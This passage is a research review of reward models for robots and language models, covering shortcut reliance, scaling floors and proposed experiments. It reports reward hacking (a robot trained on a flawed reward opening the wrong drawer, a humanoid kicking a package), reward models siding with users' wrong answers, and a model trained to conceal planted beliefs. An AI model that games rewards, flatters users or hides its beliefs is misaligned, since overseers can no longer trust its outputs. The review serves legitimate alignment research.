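The method of Tian and colleagues, called RAPL, starts from a pretrained image encoder $\phi$ and spends the human feedback on changing what the encoder treats as similar. A person ranks three videos. If they rank video $i$ above $j$ and $j$ above $k$, the method assumes that $j$ should lie closer to $i$ than $k$ does:

$$P(j \text{ closer to } i \text{ than } k) = \sigma\big(d(i,k) - d(i,j)\big)$$

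The distance $d$ comes from optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match the frames of one video to the frames of another. The cost $c$ of matching two frames is the distance between their encodings. Once training has adapted the encoder, the reward for frame $o_t$ is

$$r(o_t) = -\sum_{t'} c\big(\phi(o_t), \phi(o^{+}_{t'})\big)\,\mu_{t,t'}$$

where $o^{+}$ is a video of preferred behaviour and $\mu_{t,t'}$ is the share of weight that the matching assigns to frames $t$ and $t'$. In a two-frame video, each frame carries half the weight. A frame at distance 0.1 from its match earns −0.05, and one at distance 0.6 earns −0.30.

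In the main simulation, a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal, and a simulated user preferred the objects to travel together. With 150 ranked triplets, RAPL led to a success rate of about 70%, similar to training on the true reward. The same matching method with three unadapted encoders never led to a success rate much above 10%. One encoder had been trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and the other two (R3M and MVP) had been trained on first-person video of people. Training MVP further on images of the task, without human feedback, didn't help much, so unfamiliar scenery was not the main problem.

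RAPL's reward had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the true reward on this task and 0.61 on a cluttered version. The unadapted encoders scored between −0.17 and 0.08. An ordinary reward model trained on the same preferences scored 0.38 and 0.26, though it did not have the ten expert demonstrations that RAPL used for matching.

RAPL retrained only the encoder's last linear layer, so the frozen layers must have already encoded much of what the user cared about, and raw distances gave it too little weight. This supports the third view's diagnosis, although supporters of deliberate alignment would recommend RAPL's remedy.

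In tests on a real robot, a person gave 20 rankings per task. RAPL used them to generate 200 artificial rankings for fine-tuning the robot's policy. The table shows the share of 15 trials in which the robot behaved as the person wanted.

| Task | Before | RAPL, 20 human rankings | 100 human rankings | Ordinary reward model, 20 rankings | Unadapted R3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cup by its handle | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
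| Place a fork gently, holding its handle | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Hold a bag of chips by its edges | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

RAPL performed about as well as direct human labelling while using a fifth of the feedback, though a difference of 0.1 represents only one or two trials. The encoders all date from 2022 or earlier, so the comparison doesn't establish whether a 2026 model would need adapting.

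### A sentence as the reward

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, computed rewards with CLIP and used no preference data. CLIP is trained to match images with their captions, and it encodes images and sentences in the same space. The reward is the cosine similarity between the encodings of the current camera image and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling".

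A simulated humanoid learned five of eight poses perfectly, including the splits and the lotus position. It managed "hands on hips" 64% of the time and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. The researchers suspected that CLIP could not distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, and that the humanoid's round feet might make it impossible to balance on one leg.

The robot never learned to kneel with the three smaller versions of CLIP, but succeeded every time with the largest. Agreement between the rewards and human labels improved smoothly with model size, so the jump from 0% to 100% success reflects a gradual improvement crossing a threshold. This is direct evidence for the scale view, but it comes from one pose and two training runs per model, and one of the researchers judged the results.

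Two further results show that factors other than model size also mattered. With the largest model, giving the simulator more realistic colours and textures raised the success rate at kneeling from 36% to 91%. The team also tried discounting image features unrelated to the difference between "a humanoid robot" and "a humanoid robot kneeling". This improved the reward at every model size, but more for small models, as one would expect if larger models give irrelevant features less weight. Rocamonde and colleagues predicted that larger models would overcome most of CLIP's limitations.

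### General-purpose robot reward models

Newer models take a video of a robot and an instruction, and judge how well the robot carried it out. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 recordings of 14 kinds of robot and found none reliable throughout. The team's own models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, came first and fourth after training on 45,000 scored recordings, ahead of much larger general models. Robot recordings mostly show successes, so the team made artificial failures by pairing videos with the wrong instruction or cutting them short. On a real robot, rewards from the 8-billion-parameter model produced better policies than rewards from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but human-provided rewards worked better than either.

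*Robometer* (2026) describes a reward model trained on comparisons between robot runs. The model can identify which task a video shows even when the robot, camera angle and scene are new to it, but identifying a task is easier than rating how well the robot did it.

*Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) tested how often three robot reward models agreed with people's rankings of real robot runs. One was GPT-5, prompted without further training. The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of comparisons for picking up and placing objects, but on only 52% to 62% for using tools, where guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl it had been told to avoid, yet all three models kept raising the reward. The researchers attribute the disagreement with people to a shortage of recorded failures. Showing GPT-5 videos of real failures improved its agreement.

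*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the newest and broadest test, covering 27 evaluators, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The team collected 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks and labelled when each part of a task was achieved or undone. The best evaluators judged whole runs well. When GPT-6.1 Sol scored several attempts at a task, the attempt it scored highest was the most complete one at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for random choice.

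Judgements during a run were much worse. Shown a video's frames in order, GPT-6.1 Sol detected only 24% of the moments when the robot lost progress. Shown two frames at a time, it detected 36%, but two thirds of its alarms were false. General-purpose models detected dropped objects far more often than objects put in the wrong place. No evaluator could report that the camera had missed the decisive moment.

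A common accuracy measure misses these faults because it checks whether scores rise during a successful video. A score that only tracked elapsed time would do perfectly on this measure.

Liang and colleagues conclude that scale alone will not close these gaps, because larger models score much like smaller ones in the same series. The table gives the average of two F1 scores, one for detecting progress and one for detecting setbacks. A model that always predicted progress would score about 0.47.

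| Model series | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|
| VLAC, 2 and 8 billion parameters | 0.352 | 0.374 |
| RynnValue, 4 and 8 billion | 0.509 | 0.511 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 | 0.509 | 0.553, then 0.603 |

The two specialised series support that conclusion, but only over a narrow range of sizes. The general-purpose Claude models improve steadily from the least capable to the most capable. This is weak evidence for scale, because their sizes are not public and their training may differ, but it does suggest that better pretrained models help. Even GPT-6.1 Sol, which has the best score of any evaluator (0.632), misses most setbacks.

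### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer and trained it with Robometer's scores as the reward. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of runs in which the robot failed and opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. RoboReward's 8-billion-parameter model had the same fault as Robometer.

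Robometer had looked accurate before training. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But this figure is an average over two kinds of failure:

$$0.85 \approx 0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91$$

About 17% of the failures opened the wrong drawer, and Robometer ranked successes above these failures only 54% of the time. The other failures mostly achieved little and were easy to recognise. *RoboReward* reports a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policies trained on it. These results are compatible because average accuracy can predict average success without revealing one serious fault.

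Successes scored 0.64 on average and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, far above the average of 0.32 for all runs, so training made both more common. The same problem appeared on a real robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2% after training on Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training on true success.

When the researchers changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to runs that opened the middle one. It recognised drawer-opening but not which drawer the instruction named. The scores are not enough to determine whether Robometer fails to encode that detail or encodes it but gives it too little weight.

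To repair the reward, Luo and colleagues returned every object that the instruction did not name to its starting position, rendered the images again and scored the new images. With this change, wrong-drawer failures rose only from 14% before training to 16% after, and success rose as much as it did with the true reward. The repair needs no new labels, but it needs a simulator and a list of what the reward should ignore, so the developers in effect specify the relevant feature by hand.

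### Which features still need teaching

Newer pretrained models have removed much of the need for explicit alignment when the outcome is broad and visible. A developer can often ask a general-purpose model which of several attempts came closest to clearing a table, without using feature traces or similarity questions. In 2022, even a reward trained on tens of thousands of comparisons could fail at a much simpler task.

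Relations between objects are harder for reward models to judge. Even when the instruction fully specifies the middle drawer or the correct destination, current models often fail to distinguish it from a wrong one. Training on relevant real failures might fix this without developers having to align the representation itself, though Robometer's training data already included failed runs.

Rewards written by pretrained models can also fail to specify how a robot should perform a task. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid that delivered a package by kicking or throwing it, because a language model had written a reward that allowed this. After a vision-language model checked videos of the robot against each part of the instruction separately, the system revised the reward and the robot pushed the package as instructed. Pretrained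 models can therefore recognise some faults in how a task is performed if developers ask about them explicitly. The evidence is limited because the researchers also used a vision-language model to judge the results.

Personal preferences, such as how to hold a bag of chips, still have to come from the user, but a pretrained model can help a robot generalise from a little feedback. In *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), a language model infers a user's intent by contrasting preferred with non-preferred behaviour, and the robot uses that intent to decide which new situations resemble those it has learned from. Across four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, this worked better than matching objects by appearance or meaning.

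Some features, such as grip force, may not be visible at all. In one version of the feeding task, Tien and colleagues hid information about the food from the reward model. The robot brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate was 4.0%, compared with 97.3% when the reward model had that information. Developers would have to add a sensor to capture features like these.

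## Experiments that would settle the dispute

All three views are consistent with a larger reward model sometimes relying less on a shortcut. They differ on how far that reliance falls as models grow. Developers can wait for larger models if shortcuts eventually lose all their influence, but if the decline stops early, they will have to change the preference data or the representation.

### Zero or a floor

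One formula covers both possibilities:

$$b(N) = b_0 + aN^{-k}$$

Here $b$ is the reward's reliance on a shortcut, $N$ is scale, and $a$ and $k$ are positive constants. As $N$ grows, the second term shrinks and $b$ approaches the floor $b_0$. $N$ can be the number of parameters, the amount of pretraining data or the number of comparisons, but only one at a time, because each may have its own floor.

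The scale view predicts no floor ($b_0 = 0$). The selection view holds that pretraining supplies the right features but preference data do not select them. It predicts a higher floor wherever the comparisons contain too few conflict pairs. Supporters of deliberate alignment also expect a floor, and think teaching the representation would lower it the most.

Existing results cannot distinguish between these predictions. The two Skywork reward models built on Qwen3 favoured a user's wrong answer 43.1% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 23.7% at 8 billion. A curve with no floor ($k \approx 0.23$) and a curve with a floor of 15% ($k \approx 0.45$) both pass exactly through these two points.

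| Parameters | No floor | Floor of 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| 2.2 billion | 31.9% | 30.6% |
| 8 billion | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| 80 billion | 13.9% | 18.1% |
| 800 billion | 8.2% | 16.1% |

Any floor below 23.7% would fit equally well. Testing a model between the two sizes would hardly help, since the curves differ by only 1.3 points there. The study has to extend to much larger models.

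With 700 test questions, the standard error of a rate near 16% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.16 \times 0.84}{700}} \approx 0.014$$

or 1.4 percentage points. The gap of about 4 points at 80 billion parameters is three times that, which sounds like enough. But the formula has three unknowns, so some version of it will fit almost any three sizes that show a slowing decline. Only a fourth size can properly test it.

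The standard error also does not include variation between training runs. If retraining with a new random seed typically moves the rate by 3 points, the error for a single run is 3.3 points, and the gap is barely larger than that. Ten runs and 7,000 questions would reduce the error to about 1 point. More runs alone would not be enough, because they would not reduce the error that comes from using the same 700 questions.

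The percentages can also mislead because they may include errors unrelated to the user's suggestion. When Fein and colleagues had the user suggest the right answer, the smaller Qwen model still failed to choose it 16.0% of the time and the larger one 4.1%, although both had ranked the answers to the same questions correctly without a suggestion. Much of the smaller model's 43.1% error rate with wrong suggestions may therefore be general unreliability. Changing the suggestion from right to wrong multiplied the odds of a wrong choice by about 4 in the smaller model and about 7 in the larger one. By this rough calculation, the larger model responded more to the user's opinion, but it made fewer mistakes because its response to correctness had grown even more.

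A better measure compares the two responses directly:

$$b = \frac{\Delta_s}{\Delta_c}$$

$\Delta_s$ is the average change in score when an edit adds the shortcut without changing quality, and $\Delta_c$ is the average change when an edit improves quality without changing the shortcut. If $b$ is 0, the shortcut has no effect on the reward. If $b$ is 1, the two answers in a typical conflict pair score the same, and above 1 the worse answer scores higher. A negative value means that developers have overcorrected, as they seem to have done with length. If the log-odds from the two Skywork tests are used as scores, $b$ falls from about 0.71 to 0.46. This comparison is imperfect because each model was tested only on the questions it had ranked correctly. A proper study would use the same questions for every model size.

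No experiment can show that the floor $b_0$ is exactly zero, since a floor of 0.001 would look the same. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on the smallest floor that matters, perhaps 0.05, and then check whether the whole confidence interval for $b_0$ lies above or below it.

### Varying one kind of scale at a time

A decisive study would use a single model family, so that architecture and pretraining text stay the same while four other things vary:

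| What varies | Levels |
|---|---|
| Model size | 0.5, 2, 8, 30 and 120 billion parameters |
| Pretraining | 5%, 25% and 100% of the text |
| Preference data | 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million comparisons |
| Share of conflict pairs | 0%, 1%, 5% and 20% |

Training each of the 180 combinations with five seeds would produce 900 reward models. A reduced version could run every combination on the three smaller sizes and only the highest and lowest settings on the two larger ones. With three seeds for the larger models, that comes to 588 reward models, most of them small.

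The condition with no conflict pairs is the clearest test of pretraining, because any preference between quality and the shortcut must come from the base model or the training procedure. Varying the share of conflict pairs shows how much evidence it takes to change that preference, and whether larger models need less.

The reward models should start from base models without instruction tuning. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that fine-tuning on warm-toned conversations, without any preference comparisons, made five models about 40% more likely to affirm users' false beliefs. Researchers who started from chat models could mistake an effect of the models' earlier fine-tuning for an effect of scale.

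Models of every size should learn from the same labels in the same order. Researchers could follow Aouad and colleagues, who kept 300 comparisons per prompt and enlarged the data set only by adding prompts in a fixed order, so each larger set contained all of the smaller ones. If researchers added easier prompts as the data grew, they could not tell the effect of quantity from the effect of difficulty.

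A further set of runs would test deliberate alignment. People would spend the same total time as in the other runs, but use part of it to answer similarity questions or teach individual features. If this time were added to the total instead, the extra human information alone would make deliberate alignment look good.

Before training starts, supporters of each view should publish the value of $b$ they expect for the largest models. Otherwise a supporter of scale could respond to any floor by asking for a larger model, and a critic could respond to any success by naming another shortcut.

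### Four measurements

The first step is to measure availability by training probes for quality and for the shortcut on each base model, before and after preference training. The probes need examples in which the two features are uncorrelated, or the quality probe may learn the shortcut instead. Researchers should also record how many labelled examples each probe needs, since the selection view depends on which feature is easier to extract.

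To measure use, experimenters would edit one feature at a time and calculate $b$. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related measure, the average squared difference in reward between two responses that differ only in the shortcut. Squaring stops the differences from cancelling out when the shortcut raises the reward in some contexts and lowers it in others.

The study should also check whether reward models built on different base models choose the same answers in conflict pairs. This requires at least two more model families, trained on the same comparisons. Comparing choices avoids the corrections for width and depth that similarity scores need. Shared errors are more informative than raw agreement, because two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of pairs even if their errors were unrelated. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases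 from Pretraining* calls for scaling laws of this kind in both model size and the amount of preference data.

Finally, researchers would optimize the same starting policy against each reward and measure true quality. Reward models can produce scores on different scales, so the same training settings might push one policy much further than another. Researchers should therefore compare the policies at equal KL divergence from the starting policy. They also need an independent judge of true quality. Raychev and colleagues warn that their gold judge belonged to the same Qwen3 family as the judges it evaluated, so part of the advantage they measured could reflect similar preferences. Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk by using a Llama-based gold model to evaluate reward models built on Qwen3.

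| Measurement | View | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Scale | Quality becomes easier to read off than the shortcut as models grow | The shortcut remains easier to read off at every size |
| | Deliberate alignment | Some features people care about stay hard to read off until people teach them | A few labels recover every tested feature from the largest base models |
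| | Selection | Quality is readable well before the reward uses it | The reward uses quality as soon as it is readable |
| Use | Scale | $b$ falls below the agreed threshold, even with few conflict pairs | $b$ levels off above the threshold |
| | Deliberate alignment | Teaching the representation lowers $b$ more than spending the same effort on comparisons | Comparisons lower $b$ at least as much |
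| | Selection | $b$ depends mainly on the share of conflict pairs | $b$ falls below the threshold without any conflict pairs |
| Agreement between base models | Scale | Larger models agree more often, and on the better answer | Disagreement persists or grows with size |
| | Deliberate alignment | Models agree more after learning from the same similarity answers | Those answers make no difference |
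| | Selection | Conflict pairs remove most of the disagreement | Disagreement persists with plenty of conflict pairs |
| True quality under optimization | Scale | Larger reward models allow more optimization before quality falls, with no limit in sight | The gains stop while the reward still relies on shortcuts |
| | Deliberate alignment | A taught representation postpones the fall more than equal effort on comparisons | It gives no advantage |
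| | Selection | More conflict pairs postpone the fall at any given size | Their share makes no difference |

Each view could be right about some features. A study might find no floor for formatting and a high one for flattery, so it should report the floor for each shortcut separately.

### Planted-bias tests

In real preference data, nobody knows exactly how much a shortcut should count. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing the rule that determines quality and adding a shortcut that correlates with it.

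In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on comparisons between made-up hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, but irrelevant details, such as the building's age and the lobby's size, correlated almost perfectly with quality in training. The team used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly from comparisons and treats the change in a response's log-probability as its reward. The model chose the better hotel 92% of the time when the correlations held, 74% when they disappeared and 64% when they were reversed.

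A separate experiment with small neural networks varied the amount of preference data. According to *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a summary of the research, accuracy with reversed correlations stayed at about 25%, far worse than guessing, as the number of comparisons rose from 2,000 to 128,000. This is the clearest example in these experiments of accuracy failing to improve with scale.

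Moya and colleagues also proved that such a floor can exist with unlimited data. Their proof covers rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, and it assumes that differences in score are small. With one quality feature $c$ and one shortcut $s$, the shortcut's weight is proportional to

$$\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{cs}^2}$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are the preferred response's average lead in quality and in the shortcut. $\Sigma_{cc}$ and $\Sigma_{ss}$ are the average squared differences between responses in those two features, and $\Sigma_{cs}$ is the average product of the two differences. If $\Sigma_{cc}$ and $\Sigma_{ss}$ are both 1, $\Sigma_{cs}$ is 0.6, $\mu_c$ is 0.4 and $\mu_s$ is 0.3, the shortcut gets about 27% as much weight as quality. The formula does not include the number of comparisons, so collecting more data of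 this kind does not change that ratio.

In this example, however, the weight would be zero if $\mu_s$ were 0.24, because the shortcut's lead would be exactly what its correlation with quality implies. Under these assumptions, this happens when labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula with quality as the only reward. A supporter of scale can therefore accept the theorem and still expect unlimited data to remove a shortcut if annotators respond only to quality and the model can represent quality correctly. The floor arises when the shortcut helps predict the labels even after the model has accounted for quality.

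The remedy in these experiments was to add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in irrelevant features, with the winner chosen at random. If $m$ is the difference in reward between the two responses, the average loss on a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln\sigma(m) + \ln\sigma(-m)\big]$$

The average loss on a tied pair is lowest, at 0.69, when the reward difference $m$ is zero. It rises to 1.13 when $m$ is 2, so training on ties makes the reward depend less on whatever differs between the responses. Adding 30% ties with strongly contrasting details raised the hotel model's accuracy from 64% to 87% when correlations were reversed. The same amount of data with low-contrast ties raised it to only 77%. In the neural networks, making ties a quarter of the data raised accuracy from about 25% to about 70%, but only once the training set reached 32,000 pairs. The effect of the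 kind of data can therefore depend on its quantity, and a study that varied only one of them would miss this.

*Selective Tie Learning* found that a few well-chosen ties can provide much of the benefit. On a similar hotel task, training with 500 randomly chosen ties gave 74.6% accuracy when the correlations were reversed, while the 500 ties on which the original model's rewards differed most gave 92.1%. A second task added different numbers of an emoji to two real responses, with the safer response usually getting more emojis in training and fewer in the test. The same selection method raised accuracy on this task from 59.3% to 68.4%. These results support the selection view, but both language-model tasks used a model with only 1 billion parameters, so they cannot show whether a larger model would need fewer ties.

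Other tests with planted shortcuts suggest that testing only one shortcut would not settle the dispute. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared shortcuts present at rates of 10% and 90% in mathematics, instruction-following and questions about documents. Models often, but not always, did worse at the higher rate. In the robot simulations by Tien and colleagues, the learned reward for a running task was badly wrong only with the smallest data set, but in other tasks it remained wrong even with the largest.

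Conflict pairs may not be the only way to select the right feature. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), one task was to find the odd one out among five foods. A reward model trained on examples from one category, such as fruit, learned to pick whatever was not fruit, and did little better than guessing on other categories. A method that also used unlabelled examples from the new categories learned the correct rule. If this works more widely, the selection view would have to include unlabelled data from the setting where the model will be used as another way to select features.

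The best existing test across a wide range of model sizes used chatbots rather than reward models. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, a group of open models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters that share the same supervised fine-tuning data. They measured three accidental habits, including unusually short answers in Malay and Indonesian. All three models had learned the habits, and the smallest showed them most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size.

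Murray and colleagues also varied the training data directly. Tülu 3 often ends its answers to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that appears in 93% of the matching training examples. When they removed the phrase from those examples, the trained model never used it. When they mixed examples with and without the phrase, the model used it more often as the share of examples containing it increased. A study of reward models needs this kind of control over conflicting examples, but nobody has yet combined it with a wide range of reward model sizes.

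### Testing Wentworth's window

Wentworth's argument implies that as preference data grow, the learned reward should first get closer to what people value and then move away from it, as the reward model learns the errors in the labelling process. The formula for $b(N)$ cannot capture this reversal.

Researchers could look for this turning point by planting a known bias in the training labels. They would label comparisons using a known rule for quality, but add a bias that favours the wrong answer in 2% of them. They would then train reward models on 1,000 to 10 million comparisons and test them on new pairs where the bias applies, measuring how often each model picks the better answer and how often it predicts the flawed label. If the turning point exists, the first rate should rise and then fall as training data increases, while the second should eventually climb.

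A simple calculation can estimate where the turn might come. Suppose labellers follow the habit in 90% of the affected cases, and a reward model that ignores it gives the truly better answer a 90% chance of winning. Learning the habit would then reduce the loss by about 1.76 per affected case, or 0.035 per comparison overall. If a learner adopts a rule once the total reduction in loss exceeds the length of the rule's description, it would learn a habit that takes 500 bits to describe (about 350 in the units of the loss) after roughly 10,000 comparisons. Halving how often the habit applies should double that number. Real networks may not follow this rule closely, but researchers could register the estimate as a prediction and test it.

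The test needs a control in which the same share of labels is wrong at random. Random errors should not produce a turn, because they contain no pattern to learn. Repeating the experiment with different amounts of pretraining would show whether a better base model widens or narrows the window.

In the WorldPM experiments, the training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model dropped suddenly at about 12.6 million comparisons. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a more general representation of preferences. The drop could also mean that it had learned a regularity in how forum users vote, and only tests against known quality can distinguish these explanations.

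An easier check is to test the reward model on labels from a different source. In a smaller WorldPM experiment, a model trained only on votes from the mathematics section of StackExchange scored 83.3% on RewardBench, compared with 84.4% for one trained on the whole site, so it had evidently learned more than the voting habits of mathematicians. If accuracy kept rising on votes from the same site but fell on labels from elsewhere, that would suggest the model had passed the point where its reward generalizes and begun to fit the habits of that site's voters.

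### Obstacles and partial remedies

Planted tests have a known answer but are less realistic. Moya and colleagues note that quality and shortcuts are usually entangled in real preference data, so researchers cannot vary them as freely. A study should therefore include both kinds of data and check whether reliance on shortcuts is lowest under the same conditions in both.

For real responses, the best available standard is slow, careful judgement. In the discussion of *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, one commenter imagines that quick judgements correlate with true quality at 0.8 and careful ones at 0.95. Ties chosen by careful judges would reduce the weight on whatever merely looks good at a glance. The researchers agree, but add that ties cannot correct the reward for anything the careful judges miss. A test set labelled by careful judges has the same limit,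 so a floor of zero would mean only that the reward matches their judgement.

Identifying label bias requires measuring people separately. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares the preferences of models and people on pairs that isolate a single feature. Researchers can calculate $b$ for the annotators in the same way as for the reward model, and the difference is what training added. If the reward model's $b$ settles at the annotators' level, the model has label bias rather than a shortcut problem in the strict sense.

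Testers may also miss shortcuts they have not thought of, and several automated searches could help find them. Ravuru and Srivastava ask a language model to propose surface patterns as small programs, keep those that also correlate with the labels in held-out data, and edit each pattern out to see whether predictions change. On a data set of sentence pairs, this test confirmed that BERT used nine of ten patterns but the related model RoBERTa used only six, so finding a pattern in the data does not show that a model uses it. They also searched RewardBench 2 but did not carry out the editing step, so those results do not show which patterns reward models use.

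*RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for a reward model's choices in 50 pairs of responses and used them to identify possible biases. Fine-tuning against those biases improved results on bias tests more than fine-tuning on the same amount of general preference data, which again suggests that the kind of data matters.

Researchers can estimate how much a search misses by planting shortcuts and counting how many it finds. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a model that an earlier team trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, such as that they favour recipes containing chocolate, and then to conceal those beliefs. If a search finds half of the planted shortcuts and ten unplanted ones, about ten more unplanted ones remain, assuming both kinds are equally hard to find. Planted shortcuts are probably easier to find, so the true number could be higher.

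Leaked test questions would bias the study in favour of scale, because larger models memorise more of their training text. Planted tests can use newly invented hotels for every run. For tests with real questions, researchers should write new questions after the models' training cutoff and compare the results with those on older public questions of similar difficulty.

Frontier laboratories do not release their reward models, but outsiders can test their chatbots. SURF, a search tool that Murray and colleagues built, needs only the ability to send prompts. It searches for a chosen kind of failure by repeatedly combining features of prompts that have already produced it. The team used it to find that Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from late 2025, rejects correct sums such as 5 + 8 = 13. Such tests are a poor substitute for testing the reward model, however, because a chatbot's faults may not come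 from its reward. In Tülu 3, habits from supervised fine-tuning sometimes grew and sometimes shrank in the later stages of training, with no clear pattern.

A laboratory could instead score a shared set of edited pairs with its own reward models and publish only the score differences and the models' relative sizes. Outsiders could then calculate $b$ without seeing the weights. They would have to trust the laboratory to run the right models, and they would need new pairs for each round, since the laboratory could train on the old ones.
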